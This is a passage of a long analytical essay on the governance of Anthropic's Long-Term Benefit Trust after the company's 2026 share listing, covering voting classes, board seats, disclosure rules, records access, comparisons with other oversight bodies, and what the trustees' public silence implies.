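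The trust's four directors can't reliably block a proposal. A proposal passes a full board with four votes, so here too the three directors whom the trustees control outright need the seventh director to defeat it. All four also owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, so they may vote for something the trustees dislike.

The rights of consent deserve the closest reading of anything in the agreement, because Francis's phrase could cover two very different powers. One is a power to refuse a sale of the company, which would matter in a rare emergency. The other is a power to refuse the release of a dangerous model, which would involve the trustees directly in the company's main business, something Anthropic had said in 2023 it did not expect.

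### Who can overrule the trustees

For years the main worry about the trust was that investors could override it. The 2024 charter let large majorities of stockholders change the trust's powers, and investors' votes counted towards those majorities. By October 2026, loops could find no provision in the charter for other stockholders to override the trust. In a post, loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, and presumed that it would let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

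Anthropic may have removed the earlier rule from the charter, or the two readers may have understood similar clauses differently. Stein-Perlman was already puzzled in 2024 by a clause that seemed to protect the trust's powers from any vote.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read the registration statement closely, and one of his ten main conclusions was that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would give people inside the company the power to override the trust.

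The founders vote through the single Class F share, which is held by a company, Founder LLC. The share has 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast the share's vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters story based on a draft of the filing, says a majority of the seven founders decides. Four founders can therefore direct the whole 50.1%, and Dario Amodei needs three others to agree with him to do so.

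The employees vote with Class E stock, which Anthropic created for the listing. It has no economic rights and carries votes only on limited matters. According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Rijo writes that employees lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor.

This unusual electorate gives the most weight to employees who have promised to give away the most stock, so they should be less tempted than ordinary investors to override the trust for money. That probably makes it harder to override the trustees for purely financial reasons than it was under the 2024 charter. But these voters also work for the executives whom the trust is supposed to help keep in check, and they might side with those executives if the trustees tried to change the company's leadership.

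Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when its board dismissed Altman. Anthropic's employees would not need to make such a threat, because they could apparently vote with the founders against the trustees. But the founders need the employees' votes, so staff who agreed with the trustees about a safety problem could withhold them.

How strong a protection this is depends on the size of the vote required and on how widely the pledged shares are spread. If a dozen early employees made most of the pledges, the founders would have to persuade only a few old colleagues. If thousands of people hold the votes, an attempt to overrule the trust would be a very public event. (The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026.)

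Large corporate investors have become less of a worry. Zinner reports that after the sale Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares. Both hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. Google and six other technology companies bought new Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Israel told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, and investors can now check this in a document for which the company is legally liable.

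A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. It then becomes part of the 49.9% of the general vote that the founders can always outvote. The suppliers can also put pressure on Anthropic, as Zinner points out, through the conditions in the contracts under which they lend it money and rent it equipment, but those contracts give them no vote on the trust.

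Outsiders can also see much more about who owns the voting stock. The amended prospectus lists between about 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, or roughly 1.7 billion in total, including some stock options. These give the founders votes in addition to those from the Class F share. The exhibits include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

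### If a special share disappears

Anthropic also planned for the end of the founders' special vote. KSL reports that once most of the co-founders are gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size. Directors will serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. An outsider trying to take over the seats that stockholders elect would then have to win more than one annual election.

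The effect on the trust depends on whether its directors are in those groups. If a board has staggered terms, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors only for cause, meaning serious misconduct or something similar, unless the charter provides otherwise. Anthropic describes the trust as able to elect and remove its directors, but that removal power would be much weaker if trustees had to prove misconduct to use it. Lawyers would need to check whether the new charter changes the default rule.

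Otherwise the founders' departure should strengthen the trust. Class E stock expires together with the Class F share, so the people who can reportedly overrule the trustees would lose the votes that let them do so. The general vote would pass to the Class A stockholders, but they would elect only a minority of the board. According to thezvi, the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust will run it after enough of them have left.

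The 2023 announcement suggested that the trust would reach full strength within four years. The trust now has its majority of board seats, with a condition on one of them, but it may not have the strongest position in the company until several founders leave. The founders still ran the company in 2026, so this could take decades.

Anthropic also planned for the possible loss of the Class T share. It wrote in the registration statement that the aim was to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, if somebody not bound by the company's mission came to hold the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

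That fallback protects the company's purpose but leaves nobody outside the company with the job of defending it. Anthropic would become an ordinary public benefit corporation, the form it had considered insufficient in 2023. The provision still helps, because without it someone who obtained the Class T share could elect most of the board and then perhaps try to change the company's purpose.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

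A registration statement has to set out the risks of buying the shares. Anthropic included a group of risk factors on its governance, and several of them concern the trust. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report, gives the main ones:

- The interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual co-founders may differ from those of other stockholders.
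- Their voting rights do not depend on how much of the company they own, and issuing more shares will not dilute them.
- The structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or tender offer (a public bid for stockholders' shares), or to remove directors by a stockholder vote.

In the draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit reported a similar warning that the company might delay or give up opportunities in order to pursue its public benefit purpose, even if this hurt the value of its shares in the near term.

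These warnings are weak evidence of what the trustees have done or are likely to do. Lawyers write risk factors so that investors cannot later claim the company hid something, and the warnings cover things that may never happen. The phrase "may conflict with financial interests" is not evidence that the trust has ever cost the company money.

The filings are more useful when compared with what Anthropic told investors earlier. In 2024 Israel had reassured investors and customers that a sudden dismissal of the chief executive, like the one at OpenAI, could not happen at Anthropic. In 2026 the company told investors that people with no financial stake would elect most of the board and might want different things than investors do. Its lawyers had an incentive to understate the trust's power in 2024 and to overstate it in 2026. The trust's actual power is probably somewhere in between, as the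 rules about the seventh seat also suggest.

Thezvi thought Anthropic mostly used the registration statement to reassure readers, by sounding as much like a normal company as it could and downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the risk factors on governance are something of an exception, and Anthropic more likely included them out of legal caution than enthusiasm for the trust.

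### How outsiders read the filings

In the version of its report that KSL published, Reuters describes the structure as insulating Anthropic from investor pressure and places the seven co-founders at the core of the company's governance for the foreseeable future. In the filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In 2023 it had announced the trust as the body that would keep the company to that mission, but by 2026 the founders formally shared that role.

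Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared Anthropic with other companies whose founders or owners keep control after selling shares to the public, including the New York Times. The Times is the closest match because a family trust elects most of its directors through a special class of stock. But the family also owns a valuable part of the company. Anthropic's trustees have nothing to gain if its shares rise, which gives them less reason to be greedy but perhaps also less reason to pay attention.

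Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of two academics consulted for the Associated Press story. He said the trust could hold Anthropic accountable on matters such as AI safety only up to a point. According to HeadTopics, he compared the trust's position with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, when the directors had to choose between resisting Musk and their duty to accept a high price. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have been required to consider more than the price.

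His example is more about the company's legal form than the trust. At Anthropic, a buyer in Musk's position would also need the founders' 50.1%, since a merger normally goes to a stockholder vote. As long as the Class F share exists, the founders can refuse a takeover without the trustees' help. The trustees matter more when the founders want to sell and the trustees think they shouldn't. The trust's side would then need four board votes, and the seventh director would again decide whether it had them.

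Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She also described an echo chamber in Silicon Valley, where leaders sincerely believe that their work helps humanity and may not ask the right questions about how to measure whether it does. This bears on the choice of trustees, who pick their own successors and must tell a board committee beforehand. The published rules do not require them to look for somebody who doubts the company's view of itself.

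Thezvi made a related criticism, writing that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The list of trustees supports this. Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have, but the four trustees that autumn were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former central banker and an astrophysicist. Paul Christiano, who had founded an AI safety organisation, left the trust in April 2024. Trustees can take advice from specialists, and the safety policy entitles them to regular briefings, but if the company told them a model was safe, none of them would have the background to check the technical argument themselves.

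Law scholars had less time with the documents than journalists, who started with the draft in September. *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a Lawfare podcast of 10 November, is one early discussion. In it, Kevin Frazier and Roberto Tallarita treat the structure as an experiment in corporate governance. Anthropic had also called the trust an experiment in 2023. A careful legal reading of the trust agreement would probably do more to settle the remaining doubts than anything written about it so far.

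### The questions open in 2024

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* and a later post on the charter, Stein-Perlman and those who replied raised a fairly clear list of questions. Below, "partly answered" includes questions that the trust agreement should settle but published accounts of the filings leave unclear.

| Question open in 2024 | Status by late November 2026 | What the filings added |
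|---|---|---|
| Can the public read the trust agreement? | Partly answered | Rijo lists it as Exhibit 99.1; its completeness is unconfirmed |
| How many directors does the trust elect? | Answered | Four of seven, one of them only with a board committee's consent |
| Who can overrule the trust without the trustees' consent? | Partly answered | Founders and employees together, according to thezvi; the size of the vote is unclear |
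| Can Amazon and Google vote against the trust? | Answered | Their Class N shares have no vote on general matters |
| Who holds the voting shares? | Partly answered | Founder LLC's 50.1% and each founder's own shares are public; the spread of employees' Class E votes is unclear |
| How do trustees choose successors, and for how long do they serve? | Answered | By majority vote, for renewable one-year terms without a limit |
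| Which stockholders can enforce the trust agreement? | Partly answered | The percentage and the holding period should be in Exhibit 99.1 |
| Must the trustees make sure that the company earns a profit? | Partly answered | Anthropic repeats that the trust helps it balance three interests; the exact duty should be in Exhibit 99.1 |
| Will Anthropic announce every change to the trust? | Unanswered | Filing one version of the agreement is not a promise to announce later changes |
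| Why did the first election come late, and how did the trustees settle on Kreps? | Unanswered | A contract can set out a procedure for choosing directors, but it would not record how the trustees used it |

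## Requests for the trust's records and who could compel them

Only records such as the trustees' minutes, votes and advice to the company could show how they have used their powers. Almost nobody seems to have asked for these records.

### Who has asked

In 2024 Stein-Perlman and other outsiders mostly wanted contracts and voting thresholds. In October 2026 loops wished that Anthropic and the trust were "more transparent about their corporate structure", but asked specifically for the trust agreement and the voting agreement. The Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz also complained about undisclosed provisions. None of them asked for the trustees' minutes or votes, or asked how often the trustees meet or what staff and budget they have.

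Starting with the contracts made sense because a record of a three-to-two vote means little to someone who doesn't know how many votes the trustees needed. Anthropic also hadn't yet published the trust agreement, so a request for minutes would have looked hopeless.

Anthropic declined to answer journalists' questions during its listing. For the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a commentator asked about several claims in its prospectus, and the company cited the quiet-period rules, which limit what a company says while it is selling shares. It also declined to comment for the Reuters report in The Standard on who governs it. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A quiet period usually ends about 25 days after trading begins, so Anthropic should no longer be able to cite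 it from mid-December.

The nearest thing to a regular public report from the trustees is a commentary of at most two pages at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. The rest of the report assesses progress towards five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, none of which concerns how well the trust works. Still, Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". A yearly commentary is a natural place for the trustees to state how often they met and whether the company had refused them anything.

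### What a listed company must report

A listed American company has to report certain events to the SEC on Form 8-K, normally within four business days. Several of these events involve the trust:

| Event | What Anthropic must report | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| The trust elects a director between stockholders' meetings | The name, the date, any arrangement behind the choice, and expected committee roles | The other candidates and how the trustees voted |
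| The trust removes a director without cause | The fact and the date | The trustees' reasons |
| A director resigns over a disagreement with the company | The disagreement, and any letter the director wrote about it | What the trustees said to the director |
| The charter changes, or stockholders' rights change materially | The change and when it takes effect | Whether the trustees first objected |
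| The trust gains or loses a trustee | Nothing on Form 8-K | Everything |

These reporting rules would have cleared up some earlier confusion. Anthropic would probably have had to disclose that the trust had elected Chris Liddell when he joined the board. The public would also have learned of Vas Narasimhan's committee role much sooner, if the board had already planned it. Jay Kreps announced on LinkedIn in May 2026 that he had stepped down, and loops could only presume that he had a conflict of interest. Anthropic would have had to disclose his departure, but could have left out the reason unless he had resigned over a disagreement.

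Each year, a listed company also sends its stockholders a proxy statement before they vote on directors. The statement must give the number of board meetings and name any director who attended fewer than three-quarters of the meetings they should have. It must also list anyone who owns more than 5% of any class of voting stock, so Anthropic will have to list the trust, which owns all of Class T. No equivalent rule requires disclosure of how often the trustees meet or who attends.

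Another proxy rule requires a company to disclose what kind of person recommended each new candidate on its proxy card, such as the chief executive, another director or a search firm. But the card is for directors elected by stockholders as a whole, and the trust elects its directors separately. Anthropic could therefore comply fully without disclosing who suggested the trust's directors, which its announcements also left out.

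The trust's budget is more likely to become public. Companies must disclose most transactions worth over $120,000 with anyone who owns more than 5% of a voting class. If Anthropic pays the trust more than $120,000 in a year, it may have to disclose the amount.

Listed companies must also file their material contracts as exhibits, and report new ones and material amendments. These rules could cover a change to the trust agreement if Anthropic is a party to the agreement and the change is material. The exhibits allowed Rijo to report the 9% interest rate on $42 billion of notes connected with Broadcom's chips. But even a complete set of Anthropic's contracts would not include the trustees' votes or warnings.

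The reporting rules mostly cover the company, its directors, its executives and its contracts, while the trust is legally one of the company's stockholders. Anthropic has said that the trust advises its board and leadership, but giving advice is not an event a company must report. American law also does not generally require a company to promptly disclose everything investors would find important. A serious argument between the trustees and Dario Amodei could therefore stay private, unless it led to a reportable event or made any of Anthropic's earlier statements to investors misleading.

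Stavros Gadinis was more hopeful about the effect of listing. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a copy of the Associated Press story, he predicted that the public would get much more information because investors would ask questions and the company would want their trust. He seems right about the company's finances, and perhaps about its safety work. It is less clear that investors will press for details of the trustees' meetings, since they cannot vote on who the trustees are.

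### What a stockholder could inspect

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives stockholders a right to inspect some of a company's books and records. Since the listing, anyone who can afford one share can become a stockholder of Anthropic. A stockholder still needs a proper purpose connected with their investment, and curiosity about the trust would not qualify. Investigating mismanagement would, but the stockholder needs some evidence of it.

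Delaware judges used to order companies to hand over emails in some of these cases. In March 2025 the legislature narrowed the right to a list of mostly formal documents, including board minutes and the materials directors received in connection with the board's decisions. A stockholder can get other records only by showing a compelling need and proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that those specific records are necessary. But if the company has not kept basic records such as minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

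If the trustees wrote to the board opposing the release of a new model, and the directors had the letter when they voted, a stockholder with a proper purpose could probably get it. If Shah, the trust's chair, telephoned Dario Amodei instead, there might be no record to inspect. The minutes of the trustees' own meeting belong to the trust, so a stockholder could not get them under section 220 unless the company had a copy among its board papers. Anthropic could also require the stockholder to keep the records confidential, so a successful request might inform only that stockholder.

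The trustees may be better placed than anyone to use section 220. The trust is a stockholder, and directors have their own, broader right to inspect the company's records for purposes related to their role. If Anthropic refused a request under its information agreement with the trustees, the trustees could try that law or raise the matter with a director they had elected. This assumes the trust has not waived its right to inspect records.

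Stockholders could also propose that Anthropic report every year on the trust's work. But as The Standard notes, the founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to stockholder proposals, so they could defeat such a proposal.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Trustees normally have to account to the beneficiaries. Anthropic's trust has no beneficiaries, so the job of holding the trustees to account falls to the company and the stockholders who can enforce the trust agreement. The agreement's wording determines whether they can demand the trustees' records without suing.

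If they did sue, they could probably use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. That could include the trustees' minutes and emails, except for confidential legal advice. Court of Chancery files are generally open to the public, although judges allow redactions, so a lawsuit might make some of the trustees' deliberations public. A lawsuit would also mean that relations between the trustees and the company or its investors had broken down badly.

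If the trust were charitable, the state attorney general could bring such a case on the public's behalf. But Morley and colleagues cite Delaware's statute on noncharitable purpose trusts as the basis for Anthropic's, and do not explain the choice. One likely reason is that the trustees must consider stockholders' returns, which could hardly be one of a charity's aims.

Government investigators have stronger powers. The SEC can subpoena documents and testimony from almost anyone, including trustees, if it is investigating whether a company misled investors. Anthropic's registration statement described the trust as "intended to operate as an independent body", so evidence that executives were directing the trustees could give the SEC a reason to investigate. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public might learn nothing unless the SEC brought a case. Congressional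 committees can also issue subpoenas.

The SEC's staff could have asked about the trust when it reviewed Anthropic's registration statement before the sale. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that all seven drafts of the statement are now public but the staff's comment letters are not. The SEC releases these letters no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends, so the earliest they could appear is mid-December.

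The drafts are valuable because they let outsiders date a major change in who controls the company, which came during the review. According to The Legal 500, the first draft gave the founders no special share and left control with the trust, and a later draft added the Class F share. A company has no obvious reason to say in a draft prospectus whether it asked the trustees about such a change first or whether any of them objected, and the SEC's staff may have had no reason to ask.

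### Two other oversight bodies

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust and published the trust agreement in 2019. The board publishes its decisions with reasons and summarises the minority's view when members disagree, but does not name the members on each side.

The board has also published how many questions it put to Meta and how many the company did not answer. In October 2021 it complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. Outsiders could therefore see, without reading the board's minutes, that the company was withholding information from the body meant to oversee it.

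The comparison with the Oversight Board is a little unfair to Anthropic's trustees, because the board rules on individual posts, many of which were already public. A separate group of trustees looks after the board's money and formally appoints its members. That role is closer to what Anthropic's trustees do, and the group publishes much less about its work than the board does.

Stokel-Walker reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, can appoint and remove every director of that company. A public 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. By contrast, Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's case that explicitly required executives to defer to the board on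 such a decision.

As a tax-exempt charity, the foundation must file an annual public tax return listing its directors' names, pay and estimated hours. It must also state whether it kept records of its board's meetings, but it does not have to attach the records. The returns can appear almost a year after the period they cover.

| Is it public? | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI Foundation |
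|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Trust agreement reportedly filed in October 2026 | Yes | Yes, including the 2025 memorandum |
| Reasons for decisions | Brief remarks on appointments | Yes, in detail | No general requirement |
| Members' pay | No figure in Anthropic's announcements | No individual figures | Yes, in tax returns |
| Information the company refused to provide | No | Yes, as a count of unanswered questions | No |
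| Minutes | No | No | No |

The main difference between the OpenAI Foundation and the other two is that state attorneys general can ask it questions on the public's behalf. Even so, Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public". She was concerned that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's commercial company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board.

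Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the commercial board. He may be the only person with inside knowledge of both the trust and the foundation.

### How much should stay confidential

People speak less freely when they expect strangers to read what they said. A trustee who doubts the chief executive's judgment should be able to raise the doubt with the other trustees before deciding whether it is serious, but may keep quiet if the minutes will be public a month later.

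Some evidence on how publishing records affects deliberation comes from the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates, which Ben Bernanke chaired before he became one of Anthropic's trustees. The committee publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting and full transcripts about five years later. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied what happened after members learned in 1993 that their transcripts would become public. They found signs that members prepared better but also conformed more, and the better preparation seemed to matter more. Anthropic's trustees may be under more pressure to conform than central bankers, because they need their colleagues' votes every year to stay on.

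Privacy also protects candidates for the board. Few people would agree to be considered if the trustees might publish their reasons for choosing someone else. Security is an even better reason for privacy, because the trustees' briefings cover dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and a detailed account could help someone misuse a model.

Listing also means trustees now have to be more careful about what they tell a journalist or a friend, because news that they were worried about an unreleased model could move Anthropic's share price. The public may therefore hear less from them, even though a listed company releases more documents.

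The trust is meant to serve the public, but members of the public have no way to demand its records, so they depend on what the trustees and the company choose to publish. Publication could also help the trustees get information from the company, because executives would think harder about refusing a request if they knew the refusal would appear in an annual report.

There are strong arguments for keeping transcripts and briefings secret, but much weaker ones for withholding basic facts. The trustees could disclose how many times they met, what they cost, and whether the board consulted them before it rewrote the safety policy, without embarrassing a candidate or revealing anything useful to a terrorist. They could also release their votes on directors after a few years.

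Some of these figures would be easy to misread or manipulate. Four long meetings may be more useful than twelve short ones. A company could also avoid reporting any refusals by persuading the trustees to withdraw awkward requests before it had to answer them.

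## Whether silence shows weakness or quiet functioning

Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for about three years, and no published account appears to name a company decision that the trustees changed. Critics have taken both facts as signs of a weak trust. The two facts support separate arguments, because the company chose not to publish the agreement, while the trustees chose whether to use their powers and how openly. Trustees could leave a strong agreement unused or get a lot done under a poor one.

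### The unpublished rules

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic knew what outsiders needed to judge the trust and had decided not to share it. He could hardly imagine that publishing the terms would hurt the company much, especially if Anthropic only replaced the word "supermajority" with a percentage, unless the terms were weak and would make it look bad. He therefore took the secrecy as a sign of weak terms.

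Economists have a general version of this argument. Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) studied sellers who can prove the quality of their product at no cost. Buyers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent, so every seller except the one with the worst product has a reason to disclose its quality.

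Suppose five companies each have a trust that stockholders can override, and the required votes are 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55% (invented numbers). Readers prefer a high number. If all five companies kept their numbers private, readers would assume the average, 75%, so the companies at 95% and 85% would publish. Readers would then lower their guess about the other three to 65%, and the company at 75% would publish too. The company at 65% would follow for the same reason, leaving only the company at 55% silent.

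This reasoning fails if publishing itself does a company enough harm, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose the harm equals that of a 12-point drop in the company's apparent threshold. The two best companies still publish, but the company at 75% doesn't, because readers already assume 65% and the ten-point gain is smaller than the harm. Companies with middling trusts then stay silent, as well as those with bad ones.

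Disclosure had some drawbacks of this kind for Anthropic. The trust was an experiment, and people who expect to revise a contract may not want the public comparing each version with the last. But it is hard to see how these drawbacks could have been large, especially for disclosing a single percentage.

A bigger problem, which Zachary Brown had raised, is that strong terms could put off investors even as they reassured people worried about AI. About two weeks after OpenAI dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. The company was emphasizing the trust's limits when customers were nervous. So it might have preferred to stay vague even if the trust's terms were good by Stein-Perlman's standards.

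The argument also holds only if the audience punishes silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people in laboratory experiments were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information. Keeping the agreement private did not stop Anthropic from raising billions of dollars or getting the best overall grade of any AI company from the Future of Life Institute. Its major investors had probably seen the terms anyway. Publishing excellent terms would therefore have gained the company little.

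Another exception doesn't help Anthropic much. Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that buyers can't assume the worst from a seller's silence if the seller may have no information to give. Anthropic knew what its own contract said. It may not have known how well the trust would work, but it didn't need to know that to publish the agreement.

The first test of Stein-Perlman's inference came within weeks, when he obtained the charter and tentatively judged its voting thresholds reasonable. Anthropic had kept quiet about these thresholds even though they would have reassured its best-known critic.

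The 2026 filings are harder to use as a test. They reportedly contain terms critics could call embarrassing, such as the power of founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and the requirement that a committee agree to one of the trust's directors. But Anthropic created the founders' special share during 2026, and loops's description of the charter in force three weeks before the filing doesn't mention the committee's consent. So these terms probably can't be what the company was hiding in 2024. The trust agreement among the exhibits may also be a new version, so a proper test would need the 2024 text.

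The filings do support one of Stein-Perlman's premises. If Anthropic could show the agreement to every investor and competitor in 2026 without obvious harm, it could probably have done so in 2024. The company may also have disclosed more than it had to, since *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, had warned that a company could lawfully summarise or redact such an agreement in its prospectus. Disclosing the full text counts slightly in Anthropic's favour if the company volunteered it, but much less if the SEC's staff asked for it.

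So the secrecy was some evidence of weak terms in May 2024, but not much, and the charter made it weaker still.

### Five explanations for the lack of visible action

The trustees may be silent because they have no usable power and expect to lose a dispute. They cannot dismiss an executive, and since the listing they control only three of seven board seats without anyone else's agreement.

The trustees may have enough power but defer to the company. They have other jobs and depend on Anthropic for most of their information. With no AI safety researcher among them, they might reasonably accept its technical arguments every time. From outside, this would look the same as having no power, but fixing it would require new trustees rather than changes to the trust's rules.

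The trustees may be silent because they agree with management. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it lost a $200 million contract as a result. Trustees who approved of that decision had no reason to intervene. Zach Robinson may also have meant his praise of the company's leaders in the farewell that Anthropic published. But trustees with no power could agree just as sincerely, so their agreement is little evidence of how much power they have.

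The trustees may influence Anthropic privately, through the advice that the company says they give. If the advice works, Anthropic changes its plan and announces the new one as its own.

Or they may influence it without doing anything, because people at the company know what the trustees could do.

### Powers that work without being used

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich named this last kind of influence the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their behaviour to what they expect a powerful person to do, so that person may never have to give an order.

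Anthropic designed the trust partly on this principle. In 2023 it wrote that it wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" when the company faced its most consequential decisions. For example, an executive might want to cut two weeks of safety testing from a release schedule, but decide against it because she expects the directors to ask about it, since the trustees can remove some of them. There would be no vote or letter, and the trustees would never hear about the idea.

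This only works if people at the company believe the trustees would find out, be willing to act, and win. The regular briefings in the safety policy help the trustees find out. It's harder to be confident that they would be willing to act, because they are not known to have removed a director. Whether they would win probably became less certain in 2026, when the founders gained a share of control and one of the trust's seats came to depend on a committee.

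The threat of removal also can influence the directors only if they mind losing their seats. Successful executives such as Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan don't need the job, but they would presumably dislike being known as directors whom the trustees removed for carelessness about AI.

Trustees can anticipate reactions too. Stein-Perlman pointed out in 2024 that the stockholders' power to override the trust could keep the trustees from acting against stockholders' interests, even if nobody ever used it. Since the listing, the same has been true of the founders and employees. If the trustees keep their objections mild because they expect to be overruled, or the executives keep their plans modest because they expect objections, there will be no public fight, and an outsider can't tell from the lack of one which group is deterring the other.

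A power that is rarely or never used may still deter people, or it may have no effect. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, and hardly anyone thinks Parliament drafts its laws in fear of a refusal. The US Senate rarely votes down a president's choice for the cabinet, but presidents avoid people who would lose and withdraw nominees who get into trouble. Those withdrawals are evidence of the Senate's power, so people who believe the trust deters Anthropic should be able to say what evidence of deterrence they expect to see.

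### How much silence should change someone's mind

A small calculation, in which all the numbers are invented, helps here. A trust is "weak" if it couldn't or wouldn't restrain the company when it should, and "working" if it could and would. A weak trust might be silent because its trustees lack usable power or always defer, and a working one because it relies on private influence or deterrence. Either might be silent because its trustees agree with the company.

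If there were 100 weak trusts and 100 working ones, and 95 of the weak trusts and 80 of the working ones did nothing visible to outsiders in an ordinary year, then 95 of the 175 silent trusts, or 54%, would be weak. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a trust was weak should therefore raise that estimate only to 54% after a silent year.

Now suppose there is an open conflict, such as a public dispute over whether to release a dangerous model. This time 90 of the weak trusts stay silent, but only 30 of the working ones do. Of the 120 silent trusts, 90 are weak, or 75%.

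| Invented case, starting from even odds | Weak trusts that stay silent | Working trusts that stay silent | Chance the trust is weak if it stays silent | Chance the trust is weak if it visibly acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Open conflict | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

Weak trusts are nearly always quiet, so how strong silence is as evidence of weakness depends almost entirely on how often a working trust would have been quiet too.

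The last column shows that a visible act would be more informative than silence in either case. In an ordinary year, it would lower someone's estimate from 50% to 20%, a much larger change than silence produces in the other direction.

A different starting estimate would change these results. Someone who initially saw only a 20% chance of weakness would put it at 43% after a silent conflict. The 75% would also fall to 68% if outsiders failed to notice a fifth of the trusts' public acts.

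The years of silence are not really independent evidence. If the trustees have agreed to keep their advice confidential, they will be quiet every year for the same reason, and the third year adds very little to the first. Three years of ordinary silence should therefore raise the probability by less than three independent years would, which would take it from 50% to about 63%.

### Three occasions when the trust might have been visible

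Electing directors is the trustees' clearest power, and elections soon become public. If the trustees had filled the empty board seats sooner, the public would have known, so the vacancies are better evidence of weakness than the trustees' silence on most other matters. The trust left one seat vacant for about ten months after July 2024 and probably took about fifteen months to fill its third seat.

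The vacancy in 2026 is harder to excuse. Loops found Jay Kreps's seat still empty more than four months after he left, while the company was preparing the founders' special share. Trustees who expected any disagreement with the founders would have had a strong reason to restore the trust's majority quickly.

The trustees may have had a reason to wait before filling the empty board seats. A careful search for a director takes months, and a good candidate may have wanted to see the final terms of the listing before joining. The trust was also short of members, and it had reached its first board majority more than a year before the deadline Anthropic set in 2023. If a weak trust is twice as likely as a working one to leave seats empty for this long, which is a guess, the delay raises the probability that the trust is weak from 50% to 67%. But the delay suggests that the trustees were slow or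 deferential. It is poor evidence that they lacked power, since they apparently needed nobody's permission to fill the seats in 2024 and 2025.

We can infer much less from the trustees' silence about the February 2026 rewrite of the safety policy. The board had to consult them, but the consultation was private, so a working trust could easily have left no public sign. If the trustees supported the rewrite, they had no reason to speak. If they objected to part of an earlier draft and the company changed it, outsiders would have seen only the final text. Outsiders would probably have learned of an objection only if the trustees had lost the argument and then resigned or replaced a director.

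It is also quite possible that the trustees agreed with dropping the pledge to pause. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the independent researchers at GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasons for dropping it, and a conscientious trustee could have done the same.

The trust gained powers over Risk Reports in 2026, which is mild evidence that it has influence in private, because somebody must have argued for those powers. But the company may have come up with them itself, and executives lose little by giving powers to people they expect not to use them.

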